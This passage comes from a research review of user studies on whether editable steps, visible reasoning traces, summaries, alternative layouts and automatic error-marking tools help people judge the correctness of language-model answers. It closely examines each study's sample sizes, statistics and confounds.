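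The evidence that editing steps gives real control is stronger where people knew what result they were aiming for than where they had to discover what was wrong. Editable steps seem to help people carry out a decision, but there is little evidence that they help people make one. This explanation is tentative because it compares studies with different tasks and models. It would fit the data analysis experiment, where participants had the tools to fix a problem but often didn't know that one remained.

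### Could these studies have detected a real gain?

Most of the experiments had between 12 and 20 participants. That is enough to detect the increases of 1.5 to 2.5 points in felt control that Hippo and CogInstrument produced, but not a moderate change in the quality of the work.

If Stepwise really does reduce the share of attempts in which people stop too early from 36% to 22%, a study would need roughly 160 attempts with each tool to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is over four times as many as Kazemitabaar and colleagues had. Their experiment would probably also have missed any time saving smaller than about a third, because the times varied so much. Participants were also thinking aloud, which distorts timing.

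Pang and colleagues calculated their sample size in advance to detect an effect of 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers usually call large. To detect an effect of 0.5 standard deviations, they would have needed about 34 people instead of 16. The half-point rise in satisfaction with Hippo's answers could therefore be a real improvement that the study was too small to confirm.

The tasks can also leave no room for improvement. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) tested a map of a software project that developers can use to direct a coding agent. Eight developers used the map with chat and eight used chat alone, and all 48 attempts at the tasks passed every test within the time limit. On a 16-point test of how well the developers understood the features they had built, the median score was 6.0 with the map and 5.5 without it. The confidence interval ran from a large disadvantage to a large advantage for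 the map, so the study provides almost no evidence on whether the map improved understanding.

In *TaskArtisan* (2026), 10 of 12 people completed every step of a data analysis with reusable widgets, compared with 7 of 12 using chat, but with so few people this difference could easily be due to chance. The widgets took longer to set up but saved time on repeated steps, and total time did not differ reliably. They would have looked slower if the study had measured only the first analysis, and might have shown a clear time saving if it had followed people for a month.

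These null results make very large general benefits from editable steps less likely, at least for tasks like these, because the experiments had a fair chance of detecting them. They don't show that editable steps fail to improve the work.

### The value of feeling in control

A feeling of control might be worth having even if the output stays the same. People dealing with a personal dilemma have to live with the decision, and thinking through the assumptions may help them more than better advice would. One participant said they hardly needed Hippo's final answer, because "it's me who is going to deal with the situation."

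A tool can also be easier to use without producing better work. Mallavarapu and Gu found that their sliders reduced effort and frustration, but people rated their own success at six out of seven with both the sliders and chat. Someone who revises emails all day might reasonably choose the sliders because they are easier to use.

Feeling able to correct a model may also lead people to correct it more often. One analyst said they "were not scared" to make edits in Stepwise because each step had only a couple of lines. Another said that when they couldn't edit the assumptions, they would "just go with it as opposed to being critical." If editable assumptions make people more critical over months of use, an experiment lasting half an hour per tool would miss most of the benefit.

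But feeling in control could also make people check less. A third analyst "felt less need for validation" at the end because they had inspected every step. Relying on those inspections is dangerous unless they were good. *NaturalEdit* similarly warns that a readable summary of changes may make users feel more in control while hiding errors in the code.

For tasks with a right answer, the value of feeling in control depends largely on how it affects the way people check answers. An analyst who has edited six assumptions may defend a wrong sales figure more firmly than one who received it from a chatbot, because it seems like her own work. To test this, researchers would have to ask people how sure they are of answers that can be marked right or wrong, and compare how well their confidence matches their accuracy with and without editing. Hippo's study measured confidence, but its dilemmas had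 no right answers.

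## Whether reading a reasoning trace improves people's judgement

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) compared people's confidence with their accuracy when they read a model's reasoning without editing it. The researchers gave 559 people problems with known answers, varied how much of the reasoning they saw, and asked how sure they were of each answer.

### Ten logic problems

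The participants, all in the United States, answered ten multiple-choice problems like those in the Law School Admission Test. In one problem, they read Voltaire's remark that common sense is not so common and chose which of five statements was most like it. Each problem had an AI chat window beside it. Participants had to send the AI at least one message per problem and could then ask it anything else.

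Fernandes and colleagues compared three groups. The first saw only the model's answer. The second saw its full reasoning trace, followed by a button that revealed the answer. The third saw a short summary of the reasoning and then the answer. The researchers chose the problems so that the models got exactly five right. Someone who copied every answer would therefore have scored five.

| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
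|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Average confidence in an answer | 81% | 81% | 83% |
| Overconfidence, in percentage points | 19 | 27 | 22 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.289 | 0.342 | 0.296 |

All three groups did better than the models. But people who saw the full trace solved on average 0.72 fewer problems than people who saw only the answer, a difference far too large to be explained by chance in groups of more than 180. The summary made no reliable difference. By a rough calculation, its true effect lies between about 0.4 fewer problems solved and about 0.2 more, so it is unlikely to have helped much.

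Both groups that saw reasoning trusted the AI slightly more than the answer-only group did, by about 0.2 points on the five-point scale, and found it more interesting to use. Both increases are reliable, but neither group solved more problems than the answer-only group.

### Equally sure, less often right

Overconfidence in the table is a person's average confidence minus the share of answers they got right. The Brier score combines this with how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the average of

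(confidence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who is 80% sure scores 0.04 if right and 0.64 if wrong. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25, which is better than the average in any of the three groups.

The full-trace group had the worst Brier score and the most overconfidence. Average confidence was almost identical whether people saw the full trace or only the answer, although Fernandes and colleagues write that traces inflate people's confidence in their own performance. Overconfidence was 7.6 points higher with the full trace, and 7.2 of those points come from lower scores, so whatever lowered the scores also explains nearly all of the poorer calibration.

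The trace didn't help people tell which of their answers were right, either. On AUC, the measure Steyvers and colleagues used, people scored 0.56 with the full trace and 0.59 in the other two groups, a difference that could be due to chance. All three scores were not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

People also overestimate their scores in experiments that don't test reasoning traces. In an earlier experiment, reported in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people solved 20 law-school logic problems with AI. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), they scored about 3 points above a comparison standard but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. This is roughly the same rate of overestimation as in the later experiment.

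People's own reports of how carefully they check seem to be a poor guide to whether they do. In the 559-person experiment, those who said they planned, monitored and evaluated their thinking more while using AI overestimated their scores slightly more than others did. People who enjoyed using the AI more also tended to overestimate more, and Fernandes and colleagues suggest that people treat a pleasant exchange as evidence that they have done well. But people rated the AI after finishing all the problems, so those who thought they had done well may have liked it more for that reason.

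### Two other differences in the full-trace group

The harm may come from the difference in models rather than from the trace. The other two groups used OpenAI's GPT-5, which provides only summaries of its reasoning, so Fernandes and colleagues gave the full-trace group gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from the same company.

The researchers matched the two models' performance on the ten problems before the experiment. This controls for the quality of the first answer but not for the rest of the conversation. Almost a third of the full-trace group used the AI as a guide, for example by asking follow-up questions or having it break a problem down. A weaker model would probably have guided them less well. A participant's wording could also have led either model to a different answer than it gave in the researchers' test.

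The button is another difference, because it let people in the full-trace group answer a problem without seeing the model's answer. Fernandes and colleagues argue that this should have encouraged independent thinking, in which case the measured harm would be an underestimate. But hiding the AI's answer can also make people miss some correct answers. In the earlier food experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, the forcing designs reduced over-reliance without improving overall accuracy.

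The fall in scores could therefore come from the trace, the model, the button or some combination. Giving another group gpt-oss-20b's answers without the trace would show how much the change of model mattered, and repeating the test with and without the button would isolate the button's effect.

The comparison between the summary and the answer alone is much cleaner, because both groups used GPT-5 and neither had to press a button. But after every problem, people who saw a summary also rated how useful the reasoning was and whether it matched the answer, which may have made them read it more closely. They took 59 minutes on average, compared with 43 for the answer-only group, though the extra questions must account for some of the difference.

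### Full traces compared with summaries

A fair comparison would show one group a raw trace and another a summary of the same trace, then measure how well each group judges the answer. Palod and colleagues did this in their experiment on false trust, but with only about 25 people per group, they could not tell whether the two formats affected judgement differently.

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, also used traces and summaries of them, but collected only ratings. They showed people five questions about the timing of events in a passage, each with an answer and some reasoning. One group of 25 saw DeepSeek-R1's raw traces, and another saw summaries of under 100 words. People rated the summaries easier to follow, at 4.54 on a five-point scale compared with 3.46 for the raw traces, and found the raw traces much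 more mentally demanding and frustrating.

Fernandes and colleagues, however, found that people reported about the same workload with the full trace as with the summary. Participants could skim the trace or ask for something shorter, and one told the model to "dumb it down". About 10% complained that the traces were a burden. The full-trace group was more likely than the summary group to describe relying on the model for answers (35% against 28%) and less likely to describe working out their own answer first and comparing it with the model's (21% against 29%). These figures come from what people wrote afterwards about how they used the chatbot, and the change of model also affects them.

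A larger experiment kept the model the same and varied how much reasoning people saw. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to decide whether to hire candidates. Participants first decided alone, then saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and could change their minds. One group saw no reasoning, another saw three lines of argument for the recommendation, and a third saw only the first of these. Both versions of the reasoning were tidied rewrites of the model's own, so the experiment did not test raw traces.

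For the first 20 candidates, people and the AI had the same two ratings, education and experience. For the next 20, people also had a personality rating, which mattered more than either of the others. Chen and colleagues told them that the AI did not have this rating.

| | No reasoning | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, person had an extra rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
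| Gain in accuracy from the extra rating, in points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Seeing the reasoning made people agree with the AI more often, even when they knew the AI lacked the most important fact. The length of the reasoning made no reliable difference, which is surprising because people in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments were more confident in answers with longer explanations. Perhaps the extra text had little effect because every line of argument reached the same recommendation. The text also appeared at 20 words a second, several times faster than most people read, so some participants may not have read much of it.

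Chen and colleagues conclude that seeing reasoning makes people use less of their own knowledge. The smaller gain in accuracy is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it measures improvement from the first 20 candidates to the next 20. People who saw reasoning had already done slightly better on the first 20, by following an AI that was more accurate than they were, so their smaller gain may partly reflect a better start. The four-point rise in agreement when people had the extra rating doesn't have this problem, and it suggests that reasoning can persuade readers even when they have been told exactly what is missing from it.

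### Moral judgements with planted errors

Park and colleagues found that readers miss omissions more often than contradictions or invented details. They planted these errors in reasoning about 400 illustrated scenarios, each labelled as showing acceptable or unacceptable behaviour. A model wrote sound reasoning for each scenario, and the researchers prepared one version with a verdict that matched the label and one with a verdict that contradicted it.

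To plant an error, the researchers chose a sentence on which the verdict depended and changed as little as possible. For example, in a scenario where someone rides off on a neighbour's bicycle, the reasoning might rely on a sentence saying that the neighbour had agreed. The researchers would delete that sentence and edit the surrounding text to hide the gap for an omission, or make it deny something stated elsewhere in the reasoning for a contradiction. For an invented detail, they might add a broken lock that is not in the picture. Two people checked a sample of 120 altered versions and confirmed the intended error in 96% of them.

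Each participant saw one version, reported any error, and rated how far they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements. Splitting the error reports by verdict shows how much the reports depended on the verdict.

| Planted error | Reported an error: verdict matched label | Reported an error: verdict contradicted label | Trust (1 to 7): matched | Trust (1 to 7): contradicted |
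|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 27% | 4.45 | 1.97 |
| Omission | 31% | 48% | 3.72 | 1.98 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 3.10 | 1.55 |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% | 3.02 | 1.43 |

People reported far more errors when the verdict differed from the label, even in sound reasoning. They reported errors more often in reasoning with a contradiction than in sound reasoning, by 51 points when the verdict matched the label and 55 when it did not. For omissions, the differences were 27 and 21 points. Disliking a verdict apparently made people readier to report an error, but not much better at telling flawed reasoning from sound. Some of the errors reported in "sound" reasoning may have been real, since an argument for a bad conclusion presumably goes wrong somewhere.

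Trust depended even more on the verdict. The average trust rating was 3.10 for self-contradictory reasoning whose verdict matched the label, but only 1.97 for sound reasoning whose verdict did not. Across all responses, trust and agreement with the verdict were closely correlated (r = 0.82). That correlation is weak evidence on its own, because people answered the two questions one after the other, but the researchers also varied the verdict themselves. Changing the verdict moved trust by about 2.5 points when the reasoning had no planted error, while the most damaging planted error moved it by about 1.4 points when the verdict matched the label.

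Readers who missed an error trusted the system about as much as readers of sound reasoning did (3.12 and 3.23). Readers who noticed an error rated their trust at 1.99. This fits the idea that errors don't reduce trust when readers miss them, but people who already distrusted the system may have been quicker to report an error.

Omissions may also be less serious than the other kinds of error. Readers might not report a missing step because it seems too obvious to state, and people often leave such steps out of moral arguments in ordinary conversation. But Park and colleagues found that omissions were the most common fault in the reasoning that six models produced without any planted errors, so a tendency to miss them would matter in practice.

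### A flawed rationale beside a right answer

The moral scenarios have no answer that everyone accepts. The questions in *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) were factual and mostly easy to check against common knowledge. The researchers showed 68 people six answers each. Every answer came with a written rationale (a step-by-step justification) that was either sound or flawed. Some rationales ended with a sentence expressing certainty, some with one expressing doubt, and others with neither.

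One question was whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The model's answer was no, because Miami is in Florida. The flawed rationale placed Miami in California, then noted that it lies on the Atlantic and concluded that it is not on the West Coast.

| Rationale | Accepted the answer | Trust in the information (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 94% | 4.09 |
| Flawed | 86% | 3.81 |
| Ended with certainty | 96% | 4.14 |
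| Ended with neither | 91% | 3.97 |
| Ended with doubt | 84% | 3.75 |

The soundness of the rationale and the certainty wording both reliably affected acceptance. A sentence stating how sure the model was changed acceptance by 12 points, while an error in the rationale changed it by eight. The sentence was unrelated to whether the rationale was sound, so it was a useless clue for anyone who relied on it.

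Sun and colleagues interpret the effect of soundness as a sign that people use rationales to decide how far to trust an answer. Several participants described checking the steps, and one wrote that they would not trust an answer if any step was wrong. But the answers seem to have come from the fact-checking dataset, so they were probably right whichever rationale appeared beside them. Rejecting the answer about Miami because of the slip about California would be a mistake. The experiment shows that people react to flaws in a rationale, but not that these reactions help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

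The paper also states that flawed rationales lowered trust more than showing no rationale. The data can't support that comparison because every group had access to a rationale, although some people could leave it hidden behind a button.

The timing of the rationale had no reliable effect. It appeared with the answer for 23 people, after a short delay for 22, and only when they pressed a button for 23. A study with groups this small would probably detect only a large difference, about 0.6 points or more on the trust scale by a rough calculation. Acceptance ranged from 88% with the button to 95% with the delay, a difference that would be worth knowing about if it were real.

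Confident wording had a different effect in Park and colleagues' experiment. It barely changed trust but reduced the share of people who reported an error from 47% with neutral wording to 41%. Park and colleagues changed words such as "might" and "clearly" throughout the reasoning, which is less noticeable than a closing statement of certainty. They also asked about errors before trust, which may have made people pay attention to the content.

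### Readers who can judge the answer themselves

People who can already tell whether an answer is right have little to gain from reading the reasoning. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 undergraduates who had passed a maths test judged answers to competition problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's written solution. With about 150 judgements of each kind, this difference could easily be due to chance.

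Zhu and colleagues propose a measure that separates easy cases from hard ones. They sort answers into four groups by whether the answer is right and whether a reader would judge it correctly without the solution. The measure is the average accuracy across these groups once readers see the solution. A solution scores well if readers who would have misjudged the answer now judge it correctly, and those who would have judged it correctly still do.

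In tests with AI models as readers, solutions from more accurate models tended to score worse, mainly because the readers missed more wrong answers. This may be partly because a more accurate model fails only on hard problems, where errors are difficult for anyone to spot. If human readers have the same trouble, the reasoning of more accurate models will not be easier to check.

The best evidence that reasoning helps comes from a study of experts. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 radiologists diagnosed 20 patients from scans and a short description. Some worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three forms. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a diagnosis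 with little or no explanation (p = 0.040).

GPT-4's advice was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% of cases) than when it did not (75%). One analysis that adjusted for this difference still favoured showing the reasoning. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally accurate in every version, they found no significant benefit.

The study suggests that reasoning helped doctors find and correct the AI's errors, but the doctors followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning (30%) as with the diagnosis alone (25% to 31%). With the reasoning, they were somewhat more willing to follow correct diagnoses, especially when the explanation itself contained an error. The study is therefore good evidence that step-by-step advice can help experts, but much weaker evidence that it does so by exposing mistakes.

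### Judging an answer and finding an error

Someone who judges an answer has a harder job than someone who looks for a planted error. A trace can lead a reader to reject a wrong answer only if several things happen in turn:

share of wrong answers rejected because of the trace = (trace contains a visible error) × (reader reads that step closely) × (reader notices the error) × (reader concludes that the answer is wrong)

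Each term is a share of the cases left after the previous term. If the terms were, say, 80%, 50%, 70% and 80%, the trace would lead people to reject 22% of wrong answers. A researcher who plants a visible error and tells people to look for it sets the first term to 100% and raises the second to nearly 100%. If the study ends once people have reported the error, it also omits the last term. The result would then be about 70%, even though the reader and their skill at noticing errors are the same. Lim and colleagues accordingly measure error-finding separately from trust and reliance.

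In the 559-person experiment, most people with a trace or a summary used it as a guide or took the model's answer, and only a minority compared it with an answer of their own. How closely people read may also depend on how the instruction is worded. When Park and colleagues gave their planted errors to an AI model and asked whether there was any error, it caught 31% of the omissions, but it caught 79% when they first described the three kinds of error, with no increase in false alarms. People might respond differently, but a task that names the kind of error to look for probably overstates what they would catch unprompted.

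A flawed trace can still lead to a correct answer, as the Miami rationale did, so a reader who finds an error has to decide whether it affects the answer. In Park and colleagues' experiment, people who noticed a planted error rated their agreement with the verdict at 3.30 out of seven, compared with 4.08 for people who missed it. Most readers who find a mistake in the reasoning behind a delivery estimate would want to recalculate the date before rejecting it, and the trace may not help them do that.

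These terms also limit how much a better display can help. If a new layout led people to notice 90% of errors instead of 70% and changed nothing else, the share of wrong answers they reject because of the trace would rise only from 22% to 29%.

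## Whether the layout of the steps decides how well people check them

People may miss errors in reasoning partly because of how the software displays it. To check a number near the end of a long text, a reader has to scroll back to find where it came from. Two experiments tested whether other formats help, and their results seem to conflict. In one, people found errors most often with a graph and least often with plain text. In the other, plain step-by-step text did best.

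### School arithmetic as text, code and a graph

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested 125 students at two American universities. Each student saw ten solutions to school maths problems, all in the same one of four formats. The students judged whether each solution was right and, if not, named the faulty step. Nine solutions contained a planted error, each of a different kind, such as a miscount, a missing step or a wrong unit conversion.

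One problem asks for the area in square feet of a bathroom 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. The plain format gives the working as ordinary text. The stepwise format shows the same working one step at a time, with back and forward buttons. In the pseudo-code format, each line calculates a named quantity, such as the width in feet. The graph format has a node for each quantity and lines for the operations that connect them, so the width and the length both lead to the area.

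The three interactive formats also keep the problem on the left of the screen, list its key numbers underneath, and give each quantity the same colour wherever it appears. The plain format has none of these aids.

| | Plain text | Stepwise text | Pseudo-code | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions judged correctly | 73.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Faulty step identified | 66.1% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 85.2% |
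| Average time per solution | 64.7 s | 59.5 s | 60.1 s | 57.9 s |

Students were reliably better at judging solutions and finding the faulty step with each interactive format than with plain text. The interactive formats did not differ reliably from each other. Students were most satisfied with the graph and least satisfied with plain text.

### The problem with nine wrong solutions in ten

The first row of the table is weak evidence, because a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than the average with the graph. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance but say that a balanced test covering all nine kinds of error would have needed 18 solutions, too many for students to check attentively.

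Each student's expected score was

0.9 × (share of wrong solutions rejected) + 0.1 × (share of right solutions accepted)

A format could raise students' scores just by making them more suspicious. A student who rejects 70% of the wrong solutions and always accepts the right one scores 73%, while a student who rejects 90% of solutions at random, without reading them, scores 82%. These scores are close to the averages for plain text and pseudo-code. The experiment could hardly detect this effect because each student saw only one right solution, which gives about 31 chances per format to observe a right solution being rejected.

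The figures for finding the faulty step are much stronger evidence. Every solution had at least four steps, so a student who rejected every solution and picked a step at random would be right at most about a quarter of the time. Suspicion alone can't explain a score of 85%, or a lead of 19 points over plain text.

The paper's statistics probably contain a mistake. The paper gives the same result, H(3) = 13.12 and p = 0.004, for the overall differences in judging solutions, finding the faulty step and time taken. H measures how far the groups differ when all the scores are ranked together, and three separate outcomes would almost never produce the same value to two decimal places. The value for time is the least believable, because the average times were close together, individual students' times varied widely, and the researchers found no reliable difference between any two formats.

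Their comparisons between pairs of formats do have separate figures for judging solutions and finding the faulty step. The graph's advantage over plain text is clearer for finding the step (p < 0.001) than for judging the solution (p = 0.003). The main finding therefore probably stands, though someone should recalculate the overall tests from the data.

### How much the graph itself adds

Users did 19 points better at finding the faulty step with the graph than with plain text, and 13 points better with stepwise text than with plain text. The six-point difference between the graph and stepwise text could be due to chance. Most of the improvement over plain text may therefore come from the aids that all the interactive formats shared.

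Students got all the aids together, so the experiment can't show which one mattered. The list of key numbers is a plausible candidate. If a step uses 12 tiles instead of 10, the correct number is on the same screen in the same colour. The list therefore makes some errors visible as contradictions, which readers are relatively good at noticing.

The students had all taken maths beyond high school level, so they could probably have solved the problems themselves. A good layout made it quicker or easier for them to apply knowledge they already had. It might be less helpful to someone who can't tell whether a step is valid.

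### Six ways of writing out the reasoning

Lim, Shin and Hong compared formats that differ in the text itself. GPT-5 solved each problem six times, using a different prompting method each time. The simplest reasoning prompt told it to think step by step. Others had it write a plan first, divide the problem into sub-problems, or adapt a stored template for similar problems. Another format showed people the reasoning from several attempts and how far those attempts agreed. The last prompt just asked for the answer, though people still saw the response as steps.

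Lim and colleagues kept only problems that GPT-5 answered correctly in all six formats, then planted errors in some of the texts. Each of the 50 participants checked one problem in all six formats, in random order. Afterwards they chose the format they found most helpful overall.

| Format | Faulty texts flagged | Faulty step identified | False alarms | Votes for most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
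| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 (60%) | 3 of 24 (13%) | 3 |
| Plain steps | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 (95%) | 2 of 26 (8%) | 11 |
| Several attempts | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 (73%) | 13 of 104 (13%) | 0 |
| Plan, then solution | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 (57%) | 5 of 26 (19%) | 13 |
| Sub-problems | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 (90%) | 5 of 24 (21%) | 11 |
| Template | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 (52%) | 4 of 23 (17%) | 7 |

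The third column covers only cases where people named a step. The second and fourth columns also count "I cannot determine" as flagging an error, so some false alarms may just come from people who were unsure.

People flagged at least 92% of the faulty texts in every format, probably because they saw the same problem six times. Anyone who had already read a correct version knew the right answer and could look for the step that didn't match it. This makes the task much easier than checking a single trace from a chatbot. It may also help explain why people who found the faulty step chose the right description of the error only 43 times out of 109.

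The percentages are based on small numbers. For most formats, the researchers planted errors in only six texts. People found the faulty step 38 percentage points more often with plain steps than with plans. By a simple calculation, that gap is unlikely to be chance, but one unusually obvious or well-hidden error could account for much of it. The lead of plain steps over sub-problems is a difference of two people. The large gap in false-alarm rates between those two formats is a difference between two false alarms for plain steps and five for sub-problems. By a rough calculation, it would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

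If the difference in false alarms is real, it would matter a lot in everyday use. Suppose someone checks 100 answers, 95 of them correct. At the rates in the table, she would raise about 7 false alarms with plain steps and 20 with sub-problems, while catching at most five real errors.

### Did people prefer the wrong format?

Lim and colleagues conclude that people's preferences don't match their performance. The evidence is clearest for plans, which got the most votes, but people found the faulty step in them only 57% of the time. People also said they would be less inclined to check reasoning written as a plan than reasoning in any other format, although the differences were small.

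But plans received only two more votes than plain steps. When the researchers asked which format made errors easiest to detect, 16 people chose plain steps, nine chose sub-problems and six chose plans. For pinpointing an error, sub-problems got 13 votes and plain steps 10, and people did best with these two formats. Participants seem to have had a fair idea of which formats helped them find errors. Their choice of the most helpful format overall may have reflected other things, such as how well they could see the parts of the reasoning fit together.

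Even there, a visible structure helped little. When the researchers asked people to point out where the reasoning changed direction, only 60% identified any such step in reasoning written as a plan, compared with 58% for plain steps. People also disagreed widely about which step mattered most, whatever the format.

### Why the two studies disagree

Zhou and colleagues displayed the same set of solutions in four ways, so their study mostly tested layout. Lim and colleagues mostly tested ways of writing, because they had GPT-5 write six different texts and displayed them all as lists of steps. They acknowledge that the texts differ in length, wording and detail. Any of these differences could make an error easier or harder to find.

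Both results could therefore be correct. A short list of steps may be easier to check than a plan followed by its execution, and may be easier still with the problem's numbers beside it. Neither experiment contradicts this, because Zhou and colleagues did not test plans, and Lim and colleagues did not test graphs, colours or lists of key numbers.

This explanation would also fit the idea that a step is useful when it is easy to check. A list of numbers saves the reader from searching for them. A plan adds sentences to read, such as a statement that the model will calculate the width first, but these don't show whether the calculation is right. A plan may still be useful before the model starts work, when the user can change it.

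### Other layouts and longer traces

A larger experiment also kept the reasoning the same and changed its form. In *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), 204 people answered questions with the help of an AI's reasoning, shown either as text or as an argument map. The map links each conclusion to the statements that support or oppose it, and shortens each statement to a few words. GPT-5.4 produced the map, and the software derived the text from it.

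On verbal reasoning questions, people's trust matched the quality of the AI's answers better with the map than with text, especially when the questions were hard, but they found the map more demanding and less satisfying. On visual reasoning questions, they found the map more engaging and helpful, but their trust matched the quality of the answers less well. In both cases, people preferred the format with which they judged the answers less well, which is better evidence of a mismatch between preference and judgement than the two-vote lead for plans. The results also suggest that no layout is best for every task. Perhaps a diagram competes for attention when the question already requires people to study a picture.

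The texts in all these experiments were short. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) uses DeepSeek-R1's raw traces, which are much longer. Another model divides each trace into phases, such as the first solution and the checking that follows, and summarises them. People can click on a phase to see its parts and then the original text. One layout shows the phases as blocks that fill the screen, and the other shows them as a timeline.

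Eighteen people used two visual layouts, blocks and a timeline, as well as the raw text, with a different problem for each format. They tended to describe the model's strategy more completely with the visual layouts, and they reported a reliably lower workload with the blocks. Seventeen of the 18 preferred one of the visual layouts. However, 17 judged the answer correctly with the raw text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline.

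The problems were too easy to reveal a difference in checking. One asked how many clips Natalia sold in total if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. The experiment still shows that people can understand how a model worked without becoming any better at judging its answer. One participant noticed that the model had solved every problem by the end of the second phase and spent the rest of the trace going over it again. Noticing this helps someone understand the model, but it doesn't help them decide whether an answer is correct.

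The summaries may also explain the lighter workload, since people find summarized traces easier to follow even without a special layout. Felder and colleagues had planned a third layout, a graph of nodes and lines, but dropped it after a pilot with four experts. In long traces the lines crossed, and people had to search the screen for the next step. The graph that worked well for four to seven steps of arithmetic may therefore work poorly for a trace of a hundred steps.

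### Marking suspect steps automatically

All these layouts leave the reader to decide which steps need checking. Software can instead do some of the checking and mark the steps that look wrong. ReasonDiag, a tool presented in *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026), does this for long traces.

They began with a formative study of nine experienced users of reasoning models, most of them researchers or developers. Each reviewed a faulty trace and tried to find the errors and their causes. One first asked whether the plan was reasonable, another went to the key assumptions and results, and a third looked for errors where the model repeated itself. Several couldn't connect conclusions to the statements they rested on. Some searched the web to check a step, and one asked for a tool that "reviews each step and flags possible errors". Eight of the nine already read traces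 sometimes or often, so people who rarely read them may want different things.

ReasonDiag checks a trace in four stages:

1. It splits the trace into sentences, and GPT-5 picks out those that make a checkable claim.
2. GPT-5 lists the earlier sentences on which each claim depends.
3. A fact-checking program searches the web for evidence. The software marks a claim as wrong if the evidence contradicts it, and also if the sources conflict or the program finds none.
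4. GPT-5 translates the claim and the sentences it depends on into formal logic, and a program called Z3 tests whether the claim follows. One unstated assumption can be enough for the software to mark the claim.

In the paper's example, a user asks how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. The trace gives the launch year as 1992 instead of 1990, and the software marks this as a factual error. The next step, subtracting 1992 from 2025, follows from the previous one but depends on its error, and the interface can show this dependence with a red outline.

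ReasonDiag rearranges the text and also adds outside evidence, which people in earlier experiments needed to catch false statements about unfamiliar subjects. A graph alone could show that the subtraction depends on the launch date, but the reader would still have to know the date or look it up.

### How good the marks are

Chen and colleagues tested ReasonDiag's marks on 13 traces with 1,171 checkable sentences, in which people had labelled the errors by hand. On average, ReasonDiag found 80% of the errors, but only 31% of the sentences it marked were wrong. A much simpler method, which prompted GPT-5 to judge whether each sentence contained an error, found 66% of the errors, and 43% of its marks were right. The researchers deliberately favoured finding more errors, arguing that a false mark adds one more check for the user, whereas a missed error can mislead them or force them to search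 the whole trace.

Suppose a trace has 90 checkable sentences, ten of them wrong. At the average rates, ReasonDiag would mark about 26 sentences, including eight of the ten errors. A reader who checked only the marked sentences would check less than a third of the total, but she would have to recognise that 18 of the marks were false, and she would miss the two unmarked errors.

Sixteen people then used ReasonDiag on two faulty traces. On average, they rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps and 6.00 for judging whether the reasoning was correct. One mathematics student, checking a 97-step calculation, selected the final answer, followed the red lines back to the first error, and found that the model had borrowed from the thousands column without reducing the digit there. Others found the display harder to use. One said that with many crossing lines, "it becomes impossible to tell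 which node connects to which".

The student's success shows that a mark can lead someone to a real error in a long trace. But nobody used a version without marks, and the paper doesn't report how many errors people found, so the study can't show that marking improves checking. The best evidence that marking can help is still the small maze test by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which the route changed colour after crossing a wall. Those marks were always right, and anyone could confirm them at a glance.

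### What happens when a mark is wrong

ReasonDiag's false marks tend to lead to more false marks. One trace correctly stated that any sum of consecutive whole numbers is the difference between two triangular numbers (1, 3, 6, 10, 15, 21 and so on), as in 4 + 5 + 6 = 15 = 21 − 6. The fact-checking program found a similar but different claim and treated it as a refutation. The software then marked 18 sentences in a row because they depended on that statement. Elsewhere in the same trace, 98 sentences in a row were marked, out of 150 that the software could check, and only 8% of its marks were right.

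Chen and colleagues say that 44% of all false marks spread from an earlier one in this way. They point out that users can trace such a run back to its source and dismiss all of it at once. That works if the user can judge the source. Someone who has never heard of triangular numbers would see a claim marked in red, a web page that appears to refute it, and a long series of conclusions that seem wrong as a result. The false mark could then persuade them to reject sound reasoning, just as a fluent explanation can persuade people to accept a wrong answer.

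Nobody has measured how often this would happen with ReasonDiag. Both traces in the interviews contained real errors, so participants had good reason to believe at least some of the marks. All 13 traces in the technical test also contained errors, which leaves open how many marks the software would put on an error-free trace. Users would see many error-free traces with a model that is usually right.

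Missed errors may be just as harmful if people assume the software has approved any unmarked sentence. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that the amount of text each uncertainty mark covers affects how much people rely on an answer and how they verify it.

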